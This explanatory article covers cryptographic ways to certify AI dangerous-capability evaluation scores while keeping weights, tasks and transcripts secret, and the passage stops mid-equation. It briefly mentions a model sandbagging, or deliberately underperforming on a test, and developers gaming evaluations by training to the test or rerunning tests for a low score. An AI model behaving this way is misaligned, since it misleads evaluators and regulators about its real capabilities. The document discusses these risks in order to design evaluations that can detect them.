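# Cryptographic methods for disclosing AI evaluation results without revealing the underlying data

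## What is disclosed, what is kept secret, and the cryptography needed

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model questions or tasks and grades its answers. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outside organisations run others. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

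People who took no part in a test often need to know its result. A regulator, or a rival company that has promised to hold back its own model on the same terms, may want to know whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent. But the model is a trade secret, the test questions lose their value once they become public, and the answers may be dangerous to publish. Four methods are meant to convince outsiders of a result while keeping the model, questions and answers secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Functional encryption gives the recipient a key that reveals only the output of one chosen function of the data. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the machine's operator. The oldest method is a trusted auditor, who looks at everything and vouches for a short public statement.

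### One test, 200 tasks

Suppose a company has trained a new language model, and an outside laboratory owns 200 unpublished tasks on hazardous chemistry, biology and computer intrusion. The model attempts all of them and solves 36, or 18%. Everyone involved agreed in advance that 40 solved tasks, or 20%, would be the alarm level. Let $z_i = 1$ if the model solves task $i$ and $z_i = 0$ if it fails. The score is then $z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_{200} = 36$. A second run might give 33 or 41.

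Real tests look much like this. Scale AI, a data company, built a chemistry test called DualChem with a US government centre for AI standards. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. Scale's head of policy stressed that the company withholds the data because models learn tests that circulate widely.

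In the invented case, the company that owns the model is the *developer*, and the laboratory that owns the tasks and the grading method is the *evaluator*. The *recipient* is whoever needs convincing, such as a regulator, another company, a foreign government or the public. The *certificate* is the statement the recipient gets, together with whatever backs it. One organisation can hold two of these roles. A government institute that writes its own tasks is both evaluator and recipient. A developer that tests its own model on its own questions is both developer and evaluator, so the recipient has no independent party with inside access to the evaluation.

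### What the parties hide from each other

The developer's first secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. They write that a developer may also want to protect the architecture, the training data, the procedure for drawing answers from the model, and the details of its safeguards. The inference code, the software that runs the weights, reveals much of this, so it is secret too. Evaluators want access to some of these secrets. For example, a version of the model without safeguards helps them measure how dangerous it could be, but developers are least willing to release that version.

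An evaluator has two reasons to hide its tasks. If the tasks end up in training data, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out, and later scores mean little. A task can also contain harmful information, for example about computer intrusion. Methods and metrics may need hiding as well. Bucknall et al. cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and behaved differently during it. An AI developer would not need such detection software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Either side may keep its elicitation techniques secret, because a developer's techniques for getting better answers are worth money, and a developer can learn from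 an evaluator's techniques what to train against.

Transcripts, the full records of the attempts, are sensitive for everyone involved. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that an ordinary published test on bioterrorism, with questions and correct answers, would amount to a bioterrorism handbook. The 36 successful transcripts would amount to the same handbook, with the steps leading to each answer included.

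In notation slightly adapted from Bucknall et al., $P_D$ is what the developer hides from the evaluator and $R_E$ is what the evaluator requires from the developer. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap, $P_D \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's secrets also overlap with the developer's requirements, $P_E \cap R_D \neq \emptyset$. This second overlap can occur even if the developer has no interest in reading the tasks, because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator types.

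Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to this secrecy. First, outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they never see. Second, a developer who knows the evaluator's methods can help with the evaluation. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have made the audit more successful had it known more about the approach. The paper answers the first objection by proposing that evaluators be accredited, and the second by proposing that they get more access to the model. The second answer seems adequate, but under accreditation the recipient must still trust the accrediting body's word that the 200 tasks measure anything.

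### Questions to the developer, or weights to the evaluator

Someone has to put the model and the tasks on one computer, and in ordinary testing the owner of that computer can read both. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) sorts the usual arrangements by whom people must trust.

Evaluators most often send their tasks through the developer's programming interface (API), as paying customers do. The developer keeps the weights, and its servers receive every task in plain text. Contracts and "zero retention" settings forbid the developer to keep the tasks, but the evaluator cannot check whether it complies. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe trying candidate questions for a set of ten unpublished mathematics research problems on commercial models. They switched off data sharing for training, but noted that Google would still retain their queries for 3 days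 and OpenAI for 30. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which estimated that researchers had passed 4.7 million test items, from 263 different tests, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while evaluating them, though the models were not necessarily trained on those items. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite strong evidence of contamination from leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models that another team examined.

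In the reverse arrangement, the evaluator receives the weights and runs the test on its own machines. If the weights are already public, this reveals nothing new. If the model is proprietary, the developer must trust the evaluator to protect its most valuable asset, and everyone else must trust the evaluator to run the test honestly. According to the same 2026 paper, no outside evaluator is known to have received the weights of a leading proprietary model in readable form just to protect a test.

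Alternatively, both sides can give their secrets to a third party. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started such a programme in July 2026, in which data owners submit tests, developers submit models, and the institute runs them in a closed environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Both sides must then trust the institute, which holds both sets of secrets.

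In practice, evaluators usually give their questions to the developer, rather than the developer giving up its weights. Outside evaluation of leading models has largely been voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse, and the evaluator has little bargaining power. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the same choice between giving up prompts and giving up weights in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and present a test of a Gemini model inside secure hardware as the way to avoid it.

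### Three demands

Discussions of secret evaluations tend not to distinguish between three demands. The recipient wants the result to be correct, meaning that the model in question got the reported score on the specified tasks under the agreed grading. The developer and the evaluator want their inputs to stay hidden during the computation. They also want the released result not to reveal too much by itself.

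Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A developer that counts 46 solved tasks and publishes 36 has lied about the result without leaking any data. A test through an API may produce an accurate count of 36 and a harmless announcement, but leave all 200 tasks in the developer's logs. Or the parties might keep every input secret and prove every step, then publish the list of the 36 solved tasks, which would show a would-be poisoner what the model can help with.

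Cryptography can show that a result was computed correctly while keeping the inputs hidden, but it cannot decide how much to release. A valid proof that the model solved task 17 still reveals that fact to everyone who sees it. A correct result can also be misleading. If the model held back during the test (*sandbagging*), whether because its developer trained it to or because it chose to, then 36 is the correct count but understates what the model can do.

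*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework for such questions. It uses "structured transparency" to mean any arrangement that enforces agreed rules on who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. The paper divides structured transparency into five parts, which apply to the 200-task test as follows.

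| Component | In the 200-task test |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody learns the weights or the tasks while the test runs |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the released result to the tasks, the answers or the model |
| Input verification | The agreed model and the agreed tasks went in |
| Output verification | The grading and the count ran as agreed |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change these rules alone, for instance to demand the transcripts later |

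The two kinds of verification together correspond to the demand for correctness, input privacy to the demand for hidden inputs, and output privacy to the demand for a result that reveals little. Flow governance matches none of the three demands. It is largely a matter for contracts and institutions, though cryptography can help by requiring several parties to act together.

The framework also names three obstacles. First, once someone has a copy of a file, its owner can no longer control it. Second, proving one fact can mean revealing others. A driver's licence proves its holder's age only by also showing their name and address, and an evaluator would ordinarily prove a score of 36 by showing 200 transcripts. Third, an overseer who sees everything in order to protect the others needs an overseer too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*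 (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and adds the "edit problem", which is that the recipient of an audited model cannot tell whether someone altered it after the audit. Both papers deal with how to achieve a given flow of information, and the 2020 paper deliberately leaves open which flow is right and for whom.

### What the parties could release

For the 200-task test, the choices run from everything to almost nothing:

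1. All 200 transcripts with their grades. The recipient can regrade every answer, and anyone else who gets hold of them has 36 worked solutions to hazardous tasks.
2. The text of the tasks, with a pass or fail for each. The solutions stay secret, but the test is finished, because any developer can now train on it.
3. The passes and fails under bare task numbers. To a stranger this is a row of 36 ones and 164 zeros. To anyone who knows the tasks it is a map of the model's abilities.
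4. Subtotals by field, such as chemistry or computer intrusion.
5. The total: 36 of 200.
6. A range, for example "between 30 and 39".
7. One answer to one question: did the model stay below 40? Yes.

The last of these is a *threshold certificate*. Someone who knows the total can work out the range and the "yes" answer, but nobody can recover the total of 36 from the "yes", since any score from 0 to 39 would give the same answer. Each item is only useful if it is labeled with the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts.

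Different recipients can get different items. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that audits of AI companies give the public a summary or redacted report, and give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators.

### Hash, commitment, signature, encryption

The more elaborate methods draw on four basic tools.

A **hash function** turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If an evaluator publishes the hash of its task file in March and tests a second model in June, an auditor can hash the June file and compare the two strings. A match means that nobody has swapped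 the tasks. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes this for comparing two models on one hidden test, but notes that results on a private test are "information-free in a vacuum". A score of 36 on unknown tasks is hard to interpret without a second score for comparison or someone to vouch for the tasks.

Hashes hide long, unpredictable files well but short ones badly. Bricman suggests publishing hazardous questions openly with only the hashes of their answers, so that a developer can hash its model's answer and look for a match. He warns that this fails for a yes-or-no question, because an attacker can hash both words. A score from 0 to 200 has the same weakness, because there are only 201 possibilities. Bricman recommends hash functions slow enough that one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute, but at that rate an attacker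 could still try all 201 scores in under three and a half hours. He also mixes the question into each hash as a "salt", which stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for use against many questions. Because the salt is public, they can still try guesses against any one answer.

A **commitment** repairs this with a random value that stays secret. The developer picks a long random number $r$, joins it to the score, and publishes

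$$c = H(r \,\|\, 36),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean "followed by". Trying all 201 scores no longer helps, because the attacker would have to guess $r$ too, and with 256 random bits that is hopeless. Cryptographers call this property *hiding*. The developer, for its part, cannot later claim that the number was 29, since it would need another random value that gives the same $c$ with 29. That property is *binding*. To open the commitment the developer reveals $r$ and 36, and anyone can recompute the hash. The same trick works for the tasks, the answers or the weights, and a commitment to the weights is a partial remedy for the edit problem: a quietly altered model will no longer match.

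A **digital signature** ties a statement to its signer. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. If the evaluator signs "this model, these tasks, 36 of 200", the regulator can tell that the statement came from the evaluator and that nobody has since changed the 36 to 26, but not whether the evaluator counted correctly. The regulator must also know whose public key it is using. Trask and colleagues (2026) explain that for secure hardware, the manufacturer vouches for each chip's key, and the chip signs a hash of the software it is running.

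**Encryption** scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it. In February 2026, Abouzaid and his fellow mathematicians published their ten problems with encrypted answers, then released the answers in readable form on the 13th. Until then, anyone could try the problems on an AI system without readable answers being available online. Encryption does not in general bind an author to one answer, as a commitment does. With some ciphers, a dishonest author could later choose a key that decrypts the same text to a different answer, so an author who needs to rule that out should also publish a commitment.

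Encryption protects the 200 tasks in transit and on disk. But someone usually has to decrypt a task before the model can attempt it, and whoever controls that machine can then read it. With encryption and commitments alone, the developer must open all 200 committed answers to show that 36 follows from them.

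## Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that 36 is the correct total without opening any of the 200 answers. A *prover* knows some secret data, called the *witness*, and wants to convince a *verifier* of a statement about it. In the simplest version of the test, the developer is the prover and the recipient is the verifier. The witness is the model's weights and all the numbers the model computes while producing its answers.

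Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, sort such proofs by what they cover. A proof of training shows that the weights came from a declared training procedure. A proof of inference shows that one output came from a specified model and input. A proof of testing shows that a reported score follows from a declared test and a committed model. An evaluation certificate needs a proof of testing, which developers usually build by proving many inferences and then proving that the results were counted correctly.

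### What the proof guarantees

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) spells out the standard properties of a zero-knowledge proof for an evaluation. *Completeness* means an honest verifier accepts if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules. *Soundness* means a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. A developer whose committed model solved 46 tasks cannot prove that it solved 36, and cannot substitute other weights or another grading rule. *Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement.

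Soundness comes from random checks, and a single check that takes little computation can cover a million steps. In many proof systems, the prover encodes the numbers in a computation as a polynomial and commits to it. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than one million points. If the verifier compares them at one point picked at random from about $2^{254}$ possibilities, a wrong polynomial passes with a probability of at most about one in $2^{234}$.

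A proof is *succinct* if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers, so the recipient does not need the developer's hardware. It is *non-interactive* if the prover sends one file and answers no questions. A regulator and a rival company can then verify the same file, years apart, without contacting the developer. To make a proof non-interactive, the prover replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has committed to so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover cannot know the hash before fixing the data, so it cannot prepare for the check.

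Proofs with all these properties are called zk-SNARKs, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually have the witness. A hash is much shorter than a file of weights, so countless possible files share any given hash, and some of them would surely score 36. Proving that such weights exist would therefore show little, so the developer has to prove that it holds them.

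### From a neural network to an arithmetic circuit

Proof systems of this kind work on arithmetic circuits, which are lists of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Each step becomes a constraint, an equation that the numbers must satisfy. Neural networks suit this format fairly well, because most of their work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The circuit keeps a running total:

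$$m_{i+1} = m_i + x_i w_i, \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 5, the running totals are 0, 8 and 23. The constraints hold only if each total after the first equals the previous total plus the next input times its weight.

The circuit works with whole numbers, but a model's weights are fractions, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. At a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 731. Networks also contain functions, such as exponentials, that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the circuit has a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

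ezkl, an open-source toolkit for such proofs, reduces every operation to running dot products, running sums or products, element-by-element arithmetic and table lookups. Finding the largest number in a list, for example, is something a language model must do if it always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the scores are 3, 7 and 5, and the prover claims that the maximum is 7. The circuit subtracts 6, one less than the claim, which gives −3, 1 and −1. A lookup turns negative numbers into zero, leaving 0, 1 and 0. The constraints require that every result be 0 or 1 and that at least one be 1. Had the prover claimed 6, the 7 would have left a 2. Had it claimed 8, nothing but zeros would remain.

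The developer proves the score of the rounded model, whose outputs can differ from the original's by a few percent. If rounding changes two answers, the proved total could be 34 even though the original model solves 36. The developer can check for this with little computation by running the rounded model before starting on the proofs.

### From 200 proofs to one score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by Tobin South and colleagues, builds a complete evaluation scheme on ezkl. During set-up, the developer saves the model in a common file format, and ezkl turns it into a circuit and creates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The set-up also needs public parameters generated from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could undermine the proofs. ezkl takes its parameters from a public ceremony with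 many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share.

The circuit also computes a hash $H(W)$ of the secret weights $W$ in every run, and the hash is visible in every proof. If 200 proofs contain the same hash, the same weights produced all 200 answers. The weights stay secret, but the shape of the circuit reveals the general architecture.

The developer then runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records each question $x$, the answer $y$ and the hash. For each record it computes a proof:

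$$\text{Prove}(pk, W, x, y) \rightarrow \pi,$$

where $pk$ is the proving key and $\pi$ the proof. A model that writes its answers token by token needs one proof per token. Since the full answer already exists by then, the developer can compute these proofs in parallel.

Finally, the developer has to combine the proofs, and South and colleagues compare three ways to do this. The simplest is to put all the proofs in one archive with the verification key, which takes almost no extra work and lets anyone calculate whatever measure they like. But the archive contains every output, so a competitor could train a copycat model on them, and an outsider could look for things the developer never meant to report. The paper's example is a face recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much better results on white and male faces. Many people would consider this kind of outside scrutiny an advantage,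 but for the 200 hazardous tasks, the archive would contain the 36 working solutions.

The developer can also run the proofs through an aggregation circuit, which checks them all and produces a single proof with all the outputs attached. This reveals as much as the archive and takes more computation. It makes sense mainly on a blockchain.

A custom aggregation circuit checks the 200 proofs, confirms that the hash never changes, compares each answer with the correct one, and outputs only the score. A confidential evaluation needs this version, which takes the most work. Somebody has to write a new circuit for each type of test, and somebody else has to audit the code that calculates the score. Comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key is easy, but if a task asks for a working program, the circuit must prove that the model generated the tokens in the right order, then run the program and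 check what it does. South and colleagues describe this as much harder and do not report having done it.

They did prove single inferences for eight small models, on processors without graphics cards:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB | 16 MB |
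| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Multilayer perceptron (digits) | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |
| Image decoder (faces) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |

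The prover does almost all of the computation. Checking the nanoGPT proof took under three seconds, while producing it took 46 minutes and a 219 GB proving key, which has to fit in memory. South and colleagues found memory to be the tightest limit. Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took about twenty times as long as an image decoder four times its size. South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly proportional to the number of constraints, but nanoGPT had fewer than five times as many constraints as the decoder, so this rule seems to underestimate proving time when there are many constraints.

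If nanoGPT answered the 200 tasks in 100 tokens each, the developer would need 20,000 proofs, which would take about 640 days to generate one after another. nanoGPT also could not solve any of the tasks. Newer proof systems handle far larger language models, but they still require too much computation for many tests.

### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A company might switch to a cheaper model after the test, or test a version with extra safety training and then sell the version without it. Customers can check for such a swap because the proofs contain the hash of the weights. A customer who sent the question $x^*$ and received the answer $y^*$ can challenge the company to prove that weights with the certified hash produce $y^*$ from $x^*$.

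Waiting 46 minutes for each token of an answer is impractical, so South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove". The model answers at once, and the company stores a record of the question, the answer and the hash at almost no cost. It can produce the proof seconds or weeks later, either for every answer or only for those that somebody challenges. They suggest that even a late proof is useful in medical settings where a regulator has approved one particular model.

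The check shows only that the company has a model with the right hash that can produce $y^*$, not that this model produced it at the time. If the cheap model and the certified model both answer "B" to a multiple-choice question, the company passes. Long answers are less likely to match by luck, and more challenges make substitution easier to detect. Suppose a company uses another model for one query in ten, and that model's answers always differ from the certified model's. The company then passes 22 random challenges with probability $0.9^{22}$, or about 10%. A company must also store the random numbers used to generate each answer, because without them even the right model may fail to reproduce the answer.

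Someone must also pay for the proofs, and a company has a strong incentive to prove as little as possible. South and colleagues suggest that customers pay for challenges and receive a reward if the company fails. If each proof costs $c$ and an audit occurs with probability $p$, they set the reward at $c/p$, which covers the customer's costs on average. The company could pay where audits are legally required.

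For a dangerous-capability test, the check ties the score of 36 to the weights customers are using. Any further training, even a harmless update, changes the hash, so each new version needs a new evaluation or at least an explanation. The hash does not cover the software around the model, such as filters and instructions. The check also does not help if the developer trained the model to do well on this particular test and then deployed that same model. South and colleagues concede that such a model would pass every challenge.

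### The statement for the 200 tasks

Suppose first that the questions are public. Let $f_W$ be the model with weights $W$, and let $g$ be the grading rule, which gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the statement also has to fix a seed $s$, the number from which the computer derives its random choices. The developer has published the commitment $c_W = H(r \,\|\, W)$ and proves:

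$$\text{I know } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c_W = H(r \,\|\, W) \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i=1}^{200} g\big(x_i, f_W(x_i, s)\big) = 36.$$

The questions, the grading rule, the architecture, the seed, the commitment and the number 36 are public. The weights, the random value $r$ and all 200 answers are secret. If the last part reads "$< 40$" instead of "$= 36$", the result is a threshold certificate.

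If the developer could choose the seed, it could repeat the test until it got a total it liked and then prove that run. If it knew the questions early, it could train on them. To prevent this training, the protocol by Liang and colleagues has the auditor fix the scoring rule and the developer then commit to its weights before the auditor chooses and sends the questions. By then, the developer can no longer change the model. The parties could choose the seed at the same stage as the questions.

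This works well for an evaluator with a steady supply of new questions. It works badly for the hazardous tasks, because the developer reads all 200 of them, which makes them useless for testing its next model. The protocol also scores the probability the model assigns to a given text, which takes one pass through the network per text. To prove that a model solved 36 tasks by generating its own answers, the developer would have to prove the computation of every token and the grading.

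Now suppose the questions are secret. The evaluator puts its tasks and answer keys into a file $T = (x_1, k_1, \dots, x_{200}, k_{200})$ and publishes a commitment $c_T$ to it. The statement becomes:

$$\text{I know } W, r, T, q \text{ such that } c_W = H(r \,\|\, W), \ \ c_T = H(q \,\|\, T) \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i=1}^{200} g\big(k_i, f_W(x_i, s)\big) = 36,$$

where $q$ is the evaluator's random value. The recipient sees two commitments, a grading rule, an architecture, a seed and a number. South and colleagues point out that the owner of a hidden test can prove further facts about it, tied to the same hash. The evaluator might prove, for example, that $T$ contains 200 different tasks. Whether the tasks are a fair test of hazardous ability is something a person has to judge by reading them.

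To compute the proof, the prover needs the whole witness, but no single party has it. The developer has $W$ and $r$, and the evaluator has $T$ and $q$. If the evaluator gives $T$ to the developer, the proof keeps the tasks secret from the recipient and the public but not from the developer, who is the party most able to train on them. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system that proves a language model's output layer by layer, states this limit explicitly. The system can hide the question from the verifier, but the company that runs the model reads it in plain text. If the developer instead gives $W$ to the evaluator, the evaluator can compute the proof, but the developer has given away its model. Zero knowledge protects the prover's data from the verifier, but it doesn't protect the developer's and evaluator's data from each other when they have to build the proof together.

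The developer and evaluator could build the proof using multi-party computation, without revealing the weights or tasks to each other. The developer splits each weight $w$ into a random number $a$ and the remainder $w - a$, keeps one piece and sends the other to the evaluator. Neither piece on its own reveals anything about $w$. The evaluator splits its tasks in the same way. Each party can add numbers using only its own pieces, but each multiplication requires the two to exchange messages or prepare material in advance. They could instead use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of multi-party computation as high and that of homomorphic encryption as very high. Neither method normally produces a proof that outsiders can check, so the parties would have to generate the proof under the same protection, as well as run the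 model. South and colleagues cite one system that combines proofs with homomorphic encryption for several parties, but it handles image recognition networks.

So a zero-knowledge proof on its own is suitable only when the questions can become public after the developer has committed to its weights, or when the evaluator is willing to let the developer read the questions. The 200-task case meets neither condition.

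### Google's proof about a quantum attack

The best-known case of disclosure by zero-knowledge proof comes from outside AI and concerns quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, secure web connections and much else. This cryptography is secure only while nobody can feasibly work out a private key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do so, and those who have to replace the cryptography in time want to know how large. The most important measures are the number of logical qubits, which are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

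Babbush and Neven (2026) announced on 31 March 2026, in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that Google had designed two much more efficient versions of the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other fewer than 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that either could run in a few minutes on a machine with under 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

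Google's researchers had published the circuits for earlier attacks of this kind in full, but this time they talked to the US government and withheld the new circuits. They still needed to support their claim. As Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an unsupported announcement that their security is failing can itself do damage.

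What they proved is narrower than the headline. The costliest step in the attack is adding two points on the curve, and the proofs concern only circuits for this step, on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. For each of two circuits, identified by its hash, Google proved that it has a circuit within these limits which adds points correctly on all the test inputs:

| Limit proved | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
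|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli-type gates (average over the tests) | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Operations in total | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 |
| Test inputs, all correct | 9,024 | 9,024 |

Readers can calculate the rest by hand. The full attack takes 28 such additions, each with a table lookup that uses $3 \times 2^{16}$ gates. The low-qubit circuit therefore needs $28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 196{,}608)$, or about 81 million, gates and $1{,}175 + 16 = 1{,}191$ qubits, both within the announced limits.

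Google used 9,024 tests to show that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, which is enough because the attack still works if the circuit gets a small share of additions wrong. A circuit that fails on more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 random tests with a probability of at most $0.99^{9024}$, or roughly one in $2^{130}$. The program derives the inputs from the secret circuit itself, using the Fiat–Shamir idea, so that no one can pick easy ones. Google could have altered its circuit slightly to get new inputs and tried again, but at those odds no feasible number of attempts would help.

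Google used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on a secret input, instead of writing an arithmetic circuit by hand. The program hashes the secret circuit, generates the tests, simulates the circuit on them and stops with an error if any test fails or any limit is exceeded. Outsiders could download the program and the proofs, read what the program checks, and verify the proofs. They could not see the circuits, although the statement revealed two general facts about the design, which Babbush and colleagues thought would surprise nobody. The proof did not cover the estimates of physical qubits and minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware. Babbush and colleagues also note the irony that the final proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it.

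The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable use of the technique in principle, for a disclosure problem with no good precedent. Two more serious criticisms followed.

In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits presented a proof, valid under Google's verification key, of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. No such circuit exists. Bugs in Google's checking program allowed a specially prepared secret input to make it report false resource counts. Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues noted the repair in a revised version of their paper in April. Trail of Bits stressed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected, and concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than eliminating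 it.

The cryptography had worked as designed here, correctly showing that the program had accepted some secret input. In the 200-task test, the grading rule $g$ would be such a program. If a bug in $g$ let a nonsensical answer count as a failure or a success, the developer could exploit it, and no one would be reading the transcripts to notice.

The other criticism came from Gidney, a co-author of the paper. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) reported on 1 June that an outsider had matched the secret circuits after two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The proofs had leaked nothing, but Google's team had described the key multiplication technique in an earlier paper on a different subject, and Schrottenloher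 saw that it applied.

Gidney expects the same to happen in other cases. A secret solution attracts attention, and people who know that a solution exists search with more confidence. Criminals and governments also learn from an announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." That may be right for quantum circuits, which a small field of specialists was likely to improve anyway, but it is less convincing for model weights, which nobody can reconstruct by reading old papers. His point about attention does apply to models, since anyone who sees a public certificate that a model can do something dangerous learns that it is possible.

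### Why the quantum claim suited a proof

Google held everything that needed to stay secret. The tests were random points on a public curve, so no evaluator had secrets to protect, and used test inputs could be replaced from a practically unlimited supply. A short program can also compute the right answer to each test exactly. Few hazardous tasks have answers that can be computed this way. For example, someone has to judge whether a described synthesis would work, and if another AI model does the judging, the proof has to cover that model too.

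Google's test inputs were drawn at random from a known set, so the result also supported a conclusion about all inputs in that set, with a probability of error that anyone can calculate. Somebody chose the 200 tasks, so 36 correct answers have no such mathematical link to what the model can do in a real laboratory. Google's odds of passing by luck were also only one in $2^{130}$, whereas a model that solves 42 tasks on average could easily solve fewer than 40 in one run. A developer that could secretly repeat the test a few times would probably get its certificate. Deriving the seed from the developer's own commitment, as Google did for its tests, would therefore not be enough, because the developer could make new commitments until one gave a low score. The evaluator would have to contribute to the seed after the developer has committed.

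The most important distinction is between claims that something can be done and claims that it cannot. Google claimed that something can be done with a certain amount of resources, and one working example proves that, even if a better circuit exists. A proof also suits the claim that a model can solve at least 36 of a set of tasks. But a regulator worried about danger usually wants to know that the model cannot solve 40. Proving that one run scored 36 does not establish this, because the same model might have solved 50 with better elicitation or without sandbagging.

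## The cost of such proofs for large language models, and tests they cannot cover

The largest model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* had about a million parameters, and proving one token from its only language model took 46 minutes. Models that might help make a nerve agent are at least thousands of times larger. Proofs have become much faster since then, and by the newest figures one graphics processor could prove a million tokens in a few hours. But those figures come from modified models, some limited to short texts. Proofs also cover only what a computer calculates.

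### Where the cost comes from

For each token, a language model multiplies numbers by nearly all the weights it uses, and the proof has to account for every multiplication. According to *NanoZK*, one pass through the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, takes more than 100 million multiplications, and a single circuit for that pass would have over a billion constraints. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 400 billion parameters for each token, but that is still about 17 billion parameters.

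Newer systems avoid checking multiplications one at a time. Suppose a prover claims that two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ have the product $C$. Computing $AB$ in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. To check the claim, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

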